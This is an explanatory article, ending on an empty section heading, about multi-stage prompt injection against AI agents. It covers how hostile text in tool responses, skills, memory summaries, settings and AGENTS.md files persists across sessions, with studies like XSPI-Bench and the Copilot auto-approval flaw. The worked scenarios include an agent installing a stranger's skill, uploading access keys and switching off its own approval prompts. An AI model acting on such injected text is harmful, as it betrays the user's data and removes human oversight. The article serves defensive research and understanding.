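# Multi-stage prompt injection in AI agents: how attacks cross layers, persist and escape notice

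## Agents, their layers and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop to search the web, edit files, run programs and send messages. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will process, so that the model follows them as if they had come from its user or developer. The usual result in a plain chatbot is a bad answer, but an agent can act on what it reads. Many agents also keep notes, add-on packages and configuration from one run to the next, so an injected instruction can outlast the web page or message that carried it. A multi-stage injection depends on this persistence, because the instruction enters in one place, moves into another and takes effect later.

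### The agent loop

The model only takes in text (sometimes images or sound) and produces more text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else. It builds the model's context, runs its tools and stores its files. The context is all the input the model receives at a given step. Suppose a user asks for a list of unpaid invoices. The harness sends the model that request with descriptions of the available tools, and the model replies with a structured request to search the mailbox. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call. The model receives only the text that the search returned and never has direct access to the mailbox.

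A session is one bounded run of this kind, after which the harness discards the conversation history. Persistent state is everything that survives the session and can come back in a later one: memory, skills, settings, files, databases. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, write the context at each step as

*C* = *A*(*I*, *H*, *p*, *q*)

where *I* stands for the developer's instructions, *H* for the history of the current session, *q* for the current input, and *p* for the part of persistent state that the system has accessed at that step. *A* is the procedure that joins the four. The full persistent state, *P*, is usually much larger than *p*, and the gap between them matters for security: *P* determines what can survive, while *p* determines what gets to influence a particular step. A poisoned file that no later session opens does nothing. Some stored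 text enters *p* by default whenever a session starts, and some only when the agent retrieves it, opens a file or calls a tool.

### The layers

A layer is a part of the agent system that can pass text to the model or store it. Tool responses, the text that tools return, are the layer where strangers can most easily insert their own words, because they contain web pages, emails and other people's documents.

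Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard introduced in November 2024. Before it, linking *M* applications to *N* tools could take *M* × *N* separate integrations. An MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The model picks one, the client (the agent's side of the connection) sends the call, the server returns a result and the client passes it to the model. Someone outside the agent therefore writes both the description and the result. The specification's page on tool calls, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but this doesn't help if the attacker runs the server. It also requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It only recommends, with the word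 "should", that a human always be able to deny a call. According to an earlier revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles, so each application's developers have to build the consent screens and checks.

Skills are installable packages of instructions, code and resources that an agent loads for a kind of task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a header containing a name of up to 64 characters and a description, of up to 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, with no restrictions on their format. The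 folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

The parts of a skill load at different times. Anthropic explains in its engineering account of the format that, at startup, the agent places the name and description of every installed skill in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. If the model judges that a description fits the task, it reads the whole of SKILL.md, and it opens the reference files only as needed. Li and colleagues point out that the agent runs a skill's scripts without their source code entering the context, so the model sees only their output.

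Users typically consent to all this once, at installation. According to Li and colleagues, that approval covers every later session and is tied to the skill's identity, so it still applies if the author later rewrites the instructions. The header can list pre-approved tools in an optional field, which the specification marks as experimental. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies this field, while Anthropic's kit for building agents does not read it. Claude Code offers modes that isolate files and network access, but users have to switch them on.

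Every Claude Code session starts with a fresh context, so two kinds of memory file carry knowledge between sessions. People write the first kind, CLAUDE.md (or AGENTS.md, which other coding agents also read), to hold build commands, conventions and standing rules. The agent writes the second kind, which holds notes on the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic's online documentation as of November 2026, this automatic memory is on by default in local sessions. At the start of every conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory's index, whichever limit comes first, and the agent opens the more detailed notes as needed. The notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. The harness delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message, so anyone who can write to that file can insert text where the user's own requests appear.

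Settings are also small text files in the same folders as memory files, but the client enforces them whatever the model decides. Anthropic describes memory as context that the model tries to follow, without any guarantee. Settings can forbid an action outright, and they can hold hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points in a session. An attacker who alters a settings file may therefore change what the harness permits, while one who alters a memory file still has to rely on the model to follow it.

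Workspace files are the documents, data and code that the agent works on. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a session's execution context (user requests, loaded skill text, tool outputs) from the persistent artifacts it leaves behind, such as a saved summary or a database record. A later session starts without the earlier conversation but reads the artifacts because it needs them to continue the work. Other agents are another layer, because an agent that delegates part of a task reads what its helper sends back.

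### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks by the attacker's relation to the victim. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, which emerged in 2023, the user is the victim. The attacker puts instructions into a web page, document or email that someone's application may later fetch, and one poisoned page can reach every user whose application fetches it.

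David C gives a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides text in their CV instructing the model to approve the application. The candidate may then direct the system without having an account on it or any contact with its operators.

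### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old problem in database software. If a website builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's input, a visitor who types fragments of SQL, the database's command language, can change what the command does. Parameterised queries largely solved this by sending the command template and the visitor's values separately, so the database can never interpret a value as part of the command. David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites.

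A language model has no separate channel for instructions. It receives the system prompt, the user's request, the skill and the fetched web page as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can make attacks harder by wrapping outside text in markers, or by training the model to give some sources more weight than others. But the markers are also tokens, which the model has learned to respect only to some degree, whereas a database always keeps the data in a parameterised query separate from the commands. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is, and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can persuade to misuse its privileges.

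It would be hard to define a perfect separation of instructions from data, because users regularly ask agents to follow instructions in data, such as a to-do list in a file or a project's setup guide. Skills are the extreme case. Li and colleagues observe that the author's directions and the material the skill consumes are both natural language, and the model processes them identically, so the presence of instructions in a skill file is not in itself a sign of an attack.

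Protection outside the model is still possible. David C recommends ordinary, deterministic software that limits what the system can do after an injection succeeds. Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison with SQL injection, but their reason is that SQL injection mostly damages a database, while a prompt injection can do as much harm as the application's permissions and tools allow.

### Four trust boundaries

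Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, name four boundaries that a secure agent would have to maintain.

The user–agent boundary gives the user's instructions priority over outside content. An attacker crosses it when text from a web page replaces or widens the user's task. The agent–tool boundary is the rule that the agent should treat what its tools return as untrusted data. An attacker crosses it when the agent carries out a command from a tool response. Attackers often cross both boundaries at once, but a command can cross the second without openly contradicting the user, for instance by adding a step that looks like a normal part of the task.

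The tool–tool boundary should prevent one tool from steering another. An attacker crosses it when, for example, the description of a harmless-looking tool leads the agent to read a private file with a different tool and hand over the contents. The session boundary should prevent past sessions from affecting the security of the current one. An attacker crosses it when text from an earlier session changes what the agent does, or what the harness allows, after that session has ended.

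Agents cannot seal these boundaries, because ordinary work passes through them. MCP has no protocol-level session, so a server that keeps a shopping basket returns an identifier as text and relies on the model to copy it into later calls. Memory exists so that one session can affect the next. Liao and colleagues make the same point about saved files, which an agent cannot refuse entirely without breaking legitimate workflows or trust entirely without perpetuating attacks. The boundaries have to control how much authority a piece of text has after it crosses them.

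Maloyan and Namiot also state that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one boundary. This figure deserves little weight because they do not explain how they arrived at it, their comparison table rates five platforms, which cannot yield 73%, and they ran no replication experiments of their own.

### Compound chains

The CV attack lasts only one session. The hidden text enters the context, the model either follows it or doesn't, and the harness then discards the context. A wrong decision about the candidate may remain in place, but the instruction does not affect the next run.

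A compound chain is an attack whose steps take place in different layers, with each step making the next possible. For example, an instruction in a tool response might lead the agent to write a rule into memory. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a study of agents with persistent memory, describes the risk that an agent will keep an outside instruction as a rule or preference and apply it in a later session, when the original content is no longer present.

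Liao and colleagues give an example with two skills, both controlled by the attacker. In the first session, the user asks for a summary of customer support records. The summarising skill's reference guide presents an extra upload as routine record-keeping and tells the agent to list it in the summary file as a pending action. The agent does so, but no data leaves the system, so someone who reviewed only this session would find no theft. In the second session, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to the company's support portal. The submitting skill tells the agent to complete any pending actions in the file, so the agent sends one copy to the portal and another to the attacker. A reviewer who saw only this session would find the instruction in the user's own file, with no record that a skill's reference guide had put it there.

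Xie and colleagues assume a weaker attacker than one who controls two installed skills. Their attacker can supply user input, outside content and tool-integrated content, but cannot edit the stored state directly or force a later session to load it. They classify injections as direct or indirect and, independently, as session-bound or cross-session. They call the cross-session kind cross-session stored prompt injection. It requires the attacker's influence to persist in stored state, return to the context of a later session and change behaviour there. The stored words may differ from the original ones because the agent may have summarised or rephrased them. Most compound chains of interest are of this kind, but a chain can also finish within one session if the agent changes a setting that takes effect at once.

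Brodt and colleagues compared 36 studies and incidents with a seven-stage sequence that runs from initial access to the attacker's final objective. They found that many pass through four or more stages, giving the count as at least 21 in their abstract and at least 15 in their introduction. Because a stage is defined by what the attacker has achieved and a layer by where the injected text is, an attack can go through several stages without leaving the layer it entered.

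## How one tool response can lead to a lasting compromise

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why her project's build keeps failing. The agent can fetch web pages and run commands, and its harness lets it install skills without her approving each one. The attack described below is hypothetical, but every step in it uses an ordinary feature of current agents.

### From a forum reply to stolen keys

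The agent searches for the error message and fetches a forum thread. In one reply, an attacker recommends a skill package as the fix and directs coding agents to install it. The tool response brings this instruction into the agent's context among ordinary answers, and the instruction does not yet exist anywhere else in the agent system. The attack may stop here if the agent only tells the developer about the reply and lets her decide, but if the agent treats the reply as an instruction to follow, the text has crossed the agent–tool boundary.

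The agent then downloads the package into its skills folder. This crosses the user–agent boundary, because the developer asked for a diagnosis and now has standing instructions she never requested. The package may well repair the build, which would give her little reason to look further. When the session ends, the harness discards the conversation, including the forum reply, but the skill stays on disk. It would remain there even if the attacker deleted the original post.

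A week later, the developer starts a new session and asks the agent to prepare a release. The new skill's description, which is in the context from the start, lists builds and releases among its uses, so the model opens the full instructions. The agent stores nothing new at this step, but the session boundary has failed because a stranger's text from the first session now influences the second. The text also carries more authority than it did as a forum reply, because it is now loaded as one of the agent's own skills.

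The skill's instructions describe a release check that includes sending the project's configuration to an outside address. The agent reads a file that contains access keys and uploads it. This loosely crosses the tool–tool boundary, because the skill has steered a file tool and a network tool that the developer allowed for other purposes. Li and colleagues call this outcome credential harvesting in their catalogue of skill threats. They also list a possible further step, in which the skill writes to a memory file and changes the agent's behaviour in sessions that never activate the skill. Deleting the skill would then leave part of the attack in place.

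### Which links experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have run this chain from end to end. Some later accounts attribute the chain to Maloyan and Namiot, but their paper describes different skill attacks. In the closest one, the user runs a code-review skill that has shell access, and a rules file in the repository leads the agent to expose the project's secrets. No tool response prompts an installation in that attack, and nothing has to persist into a later session.

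Researchers have tested the steps of this kind of attack separately. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats in the skill ecosystem, describes how the attack begins. An attacker posts on a forum or edits a public data source, waits for a legitimate skill to fetch the text, and relies on the agent to treat it as a command.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest demonstration of what can happen next. In an isolated test network, the researchers attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's machine. In one version of the attack, a compromised agent posts a link in a shared chat. The target agent fetches the page and copies instructions from it into AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The researchers then restarted the session and looked for a file that only the planted instructions would have created.

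This worked in 51% of runs across five models, ranging from 37% with Kimi-K2.5 to 73% with DeepSeek-V3.2. A run counted as a success only if the agent also passed the attack on to others, which the forum chain does not need. With Minimax-M2.5, for which Zhang and colleagues report each phase, the instructions reached the file in 89% of runs and took effect after the restart in 74%, while 66% met all three conditions, including passing the attack on. But unlike a forum page, the compromised agent could argue with its target for up to eight turns and start again twice. For Kimi-K2.5, the retries raised success across all versions of the attack from 22% to 40%.

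Another version of the attack used a poisoned skill and succeeded in 82% of runs. The researchers had installed the skill packages beforehand, so they measured only whether the agent followed the skill's setup directions. They did not test whether the agent would choose to install the skill because of something it had read.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested the second half of the chain on a live OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail, a test account at the payment service Stripe and local files. A user installed a poisoned skill in one session, and a request in a separate session triggered it. The twelve possible harms included uploading access keys to an attacker's address. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if the agent stopped to ask for confirmation. Attacks succeeded in 55.4% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 88.5% with Claude Sonnet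 4.5, compared with 10.0% and 26.7% when nothing had been poisoned.

The attack's success depended heavily on where the skill held its harmful instruction. Opus 4.6 carried out the instruction in 3.3% of cases when it was in the text of SKILL.md. When it was inside a script, the rate was 100%, because the agent ran the script without examining it. So with the same model, the last step of the forum chain might almost always fail or almost always succeed, depending on how the attacker built the package. Wang and colleagues treat installation as certain because the user performs it, so they don't measure the agent's decision to install either.

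An attacker may be able to compromise an agent through the skills it writes for itself. Some systems automatically turn records of past work, called trajectories, into reusable skills. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, placed three poisoned records in each batch of thirty. The attacker's behaviour appeared in the resulting skill text in 546 of 600 trials on one system and 369 of 600 on another. They switched off the first system's optional quality checks. They also used harmless stand-ins for the malicious actions and never ran them, so they tested only whether the behaviour would be written into a skill, not whether an agent would later carry it out. They mention that poisoned observations from the outside world could enter such records, which would let a tool response influence a skill, but they supplied the poisoned records themselves.

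*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced similar records to the skills that systems derived from them. In 56.2% of the tasks chosen for the attack on one system and 89.2% on another, the software later selected a derived skill that a detector judged to violate policy. In a matched test, 80.0% of the attacks still worked after the researchers deleted the original records. These figures measure only skill selection, and no agent carried out a real compromise. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes a related attack in which a coding agent imitates a poisoned skill from a shared library and writes the malicious code into its own store.

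The evidence covers a fetched page that changes a startup file, an installed skill that does harm later, and past records that become skills. Some tests also combine these kinds of steps. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), for example, includes one in which a skill, a memory write and a tool call together cause a leak. Multiplying the published rates would not give a sound estimate for the forum chain, because the studies used different models and defined success differently. None of the studies measured how often an agent installs a skill because of instructions in a tool response, and the forum chain depends on that step.

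### The four stages of a stored injection

Xie and colleagues describe the general pattern, cross-session stored prompt injection, without tying it to skills. They divide it into four stages:

- **Injection**: hostile text enters through an interface that is open to untrusted content, such as the fetched forum thread.
- **Persistence**: some influence of that text remains in stored state after the session, as the installed skill does.
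- **Incorporation**: the stored influence re-enters the context of a later session, as when the model opens the skill's instructions.
- **Activation**: the influence changes an answer, a decision or an action, as when the agent uploads the keys.

The inspiration is stored cross-site scripting, a long-standing attack on websites. The attacker saves a script in a site's own data, such as a comment, and the browser of anyone who later opens the page runs it. The attacker need not still be active by then, and never has to interact with the victim. Xie and colleagues also draw a comparison with taint propagation, in which data from an untrusted source passes through several parts of a program and becomes dangerous when it reaches a sensitive operation.

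As in stored cross-site scripting, the injected text can take effect some time after it is saved, but an agent is less predictable than a browser. A browser that receives the stored script will normally run it as written. An agent may reword the text when saving it, never look it up, or read it and carry on as before, so each stage of the attack succeeds only with some probability. Cross-site scripting is usually fixed by encoding stored text so that browsers display it as plain characters. Models have no reliable equivalent of this encoding or of parameterised queries.

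*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a similar sequence for attacks that spread between agents: exposure, a write to a persistent file, re-entry and transmission. The first three steps match those of Xie and colleagues, but the last is the infection of other agents rather than any harm the attacker chooses. The agent checks the persistent file on a schedule to see whether it has work to do, so re-entry and transmission can start without a user request.

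### How XSPI-Bench measures the stages

Xie and colleagues built XSPI-Bench, a test set of 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. The tested agent resembles OpenClaw and has a memory, a file workspace and 14 tools. It runs in a sandbox, where its actions have no outside effect. The cases differ in storage location and in the attacker's goal, which may be to plant a false fact, bias a choice or alter an action.

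Each run starts from a clean sandbox. In the first session, the agent receives the adversarial request and may write to storage. The researchers then end the session, delete its conversation and keep the stored state. They start a second session with an innocent request. They detect writes by comparing the state before and after, and incorporation by tracing what entered the context. They detect activation with fixed checks where the outcome is unambiguous and with a language model as judge elsewhere. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the judge in over 98% of cases. The researchers repeat every case three times.

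Let *N* be the number of attempts, *w* the number that lead to a write, *i* the number of those whose stored text later enters the context, and *a* the number of those that achieve the attacker's aim. Then

*a*/*N* = *w*/*N* × *i*/*w* × *a*/*i*

or, in words, end-to-end success = write rate × incorporation rate × activation rate. Each rate counts only the cases that passed the stage before it. In the shopping scenario the five models gave these results:

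| Model | Write rate | Incorporation rate | Activation rate | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B end up within about six points of each other for nearly opposite reasons:

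GLM-5.1: 0.370 × 0.933 × 1.000 ≈ 0.345

Llama-3.1-8B: 0.963 × 0.744 × 0.396 ≈ 0.284

(The first product is a tenth of a point below the reported 34.6%, a gap small enough to come from rounding and from averaging the repetitions.)

With GLM-5.1, the attacker's difficulty is getting text stored. Out of 1,000 attempts, 370 would lead to a write, about 345 of those would return to the context, and all 345 would succeed. Because few attacks fail after the write, the defender of such a system should concentrate on what may enter storage, and should be able to find and remove text that got in anyway. Across the benchmark, 71.3% of failed writes were explicit refusals by the model, so a route into storage that the model can't refuse would remove most of the protection.

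Of 1,000 attempts against Llama-3.1-8B, 963 would lead to a write and about 716 would return to the context, but only 284 would have the intended effect. The final rate may be low because Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, is bad at using what it reads. The poisoned text stays in storage, where a different model might act on it. If GLM-5.1 took over the store that Llama-3.1-8B had filled, and both kept their rates, about 90% of attempts would succeed (0.963 × 0.933 × 1.000). That estimate is probably too high, because GLM-5.1's perfect activation rate covers only the injected text that it stored itself, which may well be the most innocuous-looking part. Xie and colleagues did not test such a handover, but a defender who replaces the model should not assume that the old store is safe because the old model did not act on much of it.

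In 79.4% of the failures at the incorporation stage, the agent never invoked retrieval, the lookup that would have brought the stored text back. Nothing had recognised the text as hostile, and another task might well retrieve it. If the harness loads a store by default, this stage gives no protection.

### Reading the overall figure

The end-to-end success rate averaged 41.9% over all models and scenarios. The three stage rates averaged 77.4%, 86.3% and 64.6%, which multiply to 43.2%. Multiplying the stage rates gives the exact end-to-end rate for any single set of runs, but the average of several products does not generally equal the product of the averages.

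The two models above show why. Their average write rate is 66.7%, their average incorporation rate 83.9% and their average activation rate 69.8%. Multiplying these gives 39.0%, but the models' actual success rates average 31.5%. The product is higher because it combines fairly high average write and activation rates, whereas each model is high on one and low on the other. The average can also exceed the product. In the finance scenario, the reported average is 40.0% and the product of the averages is 39.7%, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored high at every stage and reached 73.6%. The lowest result, 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B in travel, is about a tenth of that, so 41.9% is a poor guide to any particular system.

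It is also weak evidence about the forum chain. The first session gives the agent the adversarial request directly, so the write rate measures how often the agent stores something when directly asked to. An agent that encounters the same request in a web page while working on something else must first notice it and treat it as a command. The benchmark does not estimate the probability of this, which would be another factor in the product. If that probability were one half and everything else stayed the same, 41.9% would fall to about 21%. The threat model of Xie and colleagues includes outside content and tool responses, so the theory covers the indirect case even though the experiment doesn't.

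### The promptware kill chain

In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues published a seven-stage sequence they call the promptware kill chain, which covers a wider range of attacks. Promptware is their word for malware in the form of a prompt. In security, a kill chain is the series of steps in an attack, and the defender can try to interrupt the attack at any of them. The table compares their seven stages with the four stages of Xie and colleagues.

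| Kill-chain step | What the attacker gains | Counterpart in the four-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Instructions inside the model's context | Injection |
| Privilege escalation | Actions that the model would otherwise refuse | None; refusals lower the write or activation rate |
| Reconnaissance | Knowledge of the available files, tools and agents | None |
| Persistence | Influence beyond a single use of the model | Persistence and incorporation |
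| Command and control | The ability to send new instructions later | None |
| Lateral movement | Access to other agents, users or applications | None |
| Actions on objective | The theft, fraud or damage itself | Activation |

Few attacks need all seven stages. Privilege escalation here means jailbreaking, or getting around a model's trained refusals, and an attacker can skip it if the model would comply anyway. The forum chain might not need it, since installing a skill is a normal action. Conventional attackers do reconnaissance before they break in, whereas promptware does it from inside by having the model examine its own surroundings. An attacker who already knows the target can skip this stage too.

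Only command and control requires persistence, and it also requires the application to fetch instructions from the internet. The first case in the collection is an October 2024 demonstration that stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory, making it repeatedly check a public web page for new commands. The forum chain would include command and control if the skill fetched its instructions again each time it ran. The attacker could then change the target after installation without touching the developer's machine again.

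Brodt and colleagues compiled a table of 36 studies and incidents, of which 17 include some form of persistence, two include command and control, and one includes reconnaissance. None of the three cases from 2023 had persistence, while five of the twelve from 2024 did. The table shows what researchers and attackers have managed to do, but not how often attempts succeed. XSPI-Bench gives rates for each stage, and the kill chain has no equivalent.

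The kill chain also combines two steps that Xie and colleagues separate. Brodt and colleagues distinguish persistence that depends on retrieval, such as a poisoned email that the application may look up again, from persistence in a memory that enters every conversation. They write that the second kind guarantees reactivation. Results from XSPI-Bench suggest that it guarantees only that the model will see the text, because stored text that was back in the context produced the attacker's result in 64.6% of cases on average. The kill chain's definition of persistence is also broader, since it includes a hostile email that simply sits in the mailbox. Under the four-stage model, the influence must first enter through one session and then carry over to another.

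The four-stage model ends at the first successful activation. It has no stage for an attacker who later sends new instructions or for an infected agent that passes the injected text to other agents, and it does not distinguish an attack that lasts one more session from one that lasts a year. A defender could use it to find which control is failing on a given store, but would need the kill chain to assess how far the damage might spread.

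## How untrusted text gets into skills, memory and settings

In the forum example, the attacker could post on a public website but had no access to the developer's disk. The agent did, and it saved the attacker's package there. Every stored injection depends on a write like this, where a component with permission to change stored text does so because of outside input.

A user who lets an agent read something has usually not decided what the agent may do with it afterwards. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), includes the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. According to the editor's guide *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, approving a web address allows Copilot to contact the site, with no separate prompt to review the response before the model uses it. The guide advises users to treat such content as data and not as authorisation for other actions, but the model, not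 the user, processes the content.

There are five common routes into storage. Each uses an ordinary function and borrows permission that someone gave for another purpose.

| Route | Ordinary function | Permission the write borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Installing or editing a skill | Package installation or file editing | The user's right to install packages and change files |
| Saving a memory | The memory tool or a notes file | The agent's standing permission to keep notes |
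| Summarising a session | The automatic summary at the end of a session | The harness's own access to the memory store |
| Changing a setting | File editing | The user's right to configure the agent |
| Writing a project instruction file | File editing, or a contribution to a shared project | The right of the user, or of a project member, to change the project |

### Installing or editing a skill

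An agent can install a skill if it can download files and save them in the right folder. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that VS Code users could install plugins, which bundle skills with tools and other extensions. Installing one plugin can therefore add text to several layers at once. Maloyan and Namiot compare the extension systems of four coding assistants and list a review process for only one, GitHub Copilot's marketplace.

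Editing a skill that the user already trusts is less conspicuous than installing a new one. The name and description can stay the same, and the user's original approval may still apply. Agents also have legitimate reasons to edit skills. A user may ask for a correction, and some systems automatically revise skills from records of past work. All these edits require permission to change files in a certain folder, and the same permission lets an agent add a harmful step.

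### Saving a memory

An agent may save a memory because the user asks it to, or because it judges that something will be useful later. An attacker can exploit the second case with a sentence in a document that reads as a standing rule, which the agent may mistake for a lasting preference or fact. Users let the agent save memories on its own judgment when they turn memory on or leave it on. Asking them to confirm every memory would be safer, but would defeat much of the feature's purpose.

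Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes a scenario with a stronger attacker, an insider at a company whose agents run on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. The insider needs only the right to register a tool in the gateway through which finance teams reach their tools. There, the insider registers a malicious MCP server disguised as a connection to the sales software Salesforce. Agents connected to the gateway discover the new tool while running, without any change to their code, and instructions injected into its description push them to call it. The attack also poisons the agents' memory, so the insider keeps some control even after losing access to the system.

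### Summarising a session

Some harnesses save text without the agent deciding to. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on this kind of memory in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. The team built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating agents. At the end of each session, the service sends the conversation to a language model, which summarises the user's goals and the assistant's actions. The service stores the summary under the user's memory identifier (for a period the developer can set, up to 365 days) and includes it in the system instructions of later sessions.

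The conversation includes tool results, so the summarising model also receives the text of any web page the assistant has fetched. In the demonstration, the attacker persuades a user to give the assistant the address of a travel page with hidden text. This text imitates the markers that show where the conversation begins and ends, so that the attacker's instructions look like part of the summarising model's own.

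The assistant answered the user's question normally because the hidden text was unrelated to it and was meant for the summary. When the session ended, the summarising model listed the attacker's instructions as an extra topic, and the service saved them with the rest of the summary. In a later session, the assistant booked a trip for the user and sent the booking details to the attacker's server.

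The assistant did not request the save, so it had no chance to refuse it. Only the summarising model could have kept the instructions out of storage. Amazon's default template makes that less likely because it includes a direction never to forget any detail of the conversation.

Unit 42 used the default templates and Amazon's Nova Premier model, with the platform's attack filter, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. The researchers give no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work in this configuration. They do not consider the attack a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon replied that Guardrails, with its prompt-attack policy, provides effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that these built-in protections can mitigate the attack but reports no test with them on.

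### Changing a setting: CVE-2025-53773

CVE-2025-53773, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, describes an injection that led an assistant to loosen its own restrictions. The fullest account is *GitHub Copilot*, a post on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported the problem to Microsoft on 29 June 2025.

Copilot in VS Code could create and edit files in the user's project without approval. It could therefore edit the project's settings file to turn on automatic approval, which removed every confirmation. That option was experimental but came with the ordinary version of the editor.

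Text injected into a source file, a web page, a GitHub issue or a tool response led Copilot to turn on automatic approval in the settings file. The change took effect immediately, and Copilot could then run commands on the developer's machine without the developer's approval. Rehberger first used this to open the calculator, a standard harmless demonstration, and then to download malware and connect the machine to a remote server.

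The first write relied on the user's permission to edit project files. It let Copilot run any command without asking, a much greater permission that the user had never granted. The attack could finish within one session, but the setting stayed in the project folder and would have removed the confirmation for later actions too.

Reviewing the edit would not have prevented this. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the editor showed each change and let the user keep or undo it, but only after saving it to disk. Any program that watched the file could act on the change before the user answered. In GitHub's test, injected text in an issue led Copilot to alter the command that starts an MCP server. VS Code reloaded the configuration and ran the new command before the tester could respond. This attack did not need the automatic-approval setting.

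In a post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger mentions other files that Copilot could write to, including task definitions and lists of MCP servers. Developers often use several agents in the same project, so one agent could also rewrite another's configuration and loosen its restrictions.

### What Microsoft fixed

Microsoft published its advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), with the update on 12 August 2025. The advisory scores the flaw at 7.8 out of 10 and credits Rehberger and two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk. It states that a user has to trigger the payload and records no known exploitation. "Remote" in the title refers to the attacker's location, as the code runs on the victim's own machine. The CVE Program's catalogue entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), classes the flaw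 as command injection. It includes a government assessment, dated a day after the advisory, that also found no exploitation.

The advisory confirms less than later accounts suggest. It doesn't mention automatic approval or the settings file, or explain how the update works. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14 until the fix in 17.14.12, but Rehberger and GitHub demonstrated their attacks in VS Code, a different product. Rehberger does connect the advisory to his report, and writes that the August update fixed the problem.

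Maloyan and Namiot state that Microsoft's August patch required explicit user action to enable automatic approval. The closest documented change is in Visual Studio Code's release notes, *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). That version is named for August but came out on 11 September, a month after the advisory, which may explain the discrepancy.

Version 1.104 required Copilot to ask before editing certain files. By default, these included files in common system folders, files whose names start with a dot, and anything outside the project. The release also renamed the automatic-approval setting and added a warning on first use. Everyone who had enabled the setting, deliberately or not, had to enable it again. The Visual Studio Code developers explained that users had been turning it on without thinking enough about the consequences.

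The confirmation for sensitive files addresses the weakness more directly because it comes before the write. However, users can still turn on automatic approval, and since early 2026 they have also been able to do this by typing a command in the chat. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that the global version removes confirmation prompts in every workspace. If a user has already turned on automatic approval, an injection doesn't need to disable the approval step.

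### Writing a project instruction file

The same release of VS Code began to load AGENTS.md automatically. If this file is in a project's main folder, the editor includes its contents as context for chat requests. AGENTS.md is an ordinary filename inside the project, so it is in none of the default categories of files that require confirmation before an agent edits them, though users can add it. Under the defaults as described, an agent needed approval to change its settings but not to change the instructions it would read with every later request.

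In the AgentWorm experiments, the agent itself copied an attacker's text into such a file. An attacker can also add the file to a shared project and wait for developers to download it. In that case, the file is written before the victim's session begins, with the permission of whoever accepted the contribution.

Maloyan and Namiot summarise an experiment called AIShellJack, which used 314 attack texts in rules files for coding assistants. They report success rates from 41% to 84%, with attempts to steal data succeeding most often and attempts to gain lasting access least often. They describe the range as a difference between platforms but then assign its two ends to different objectives, so it is unclear what varied. The experiment starts with the poisoned file already in the project, so it measures whether the agent obeys the file, not how easily an attacker could get it accepted.

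### ClawTrojan: planting instructions over several steps

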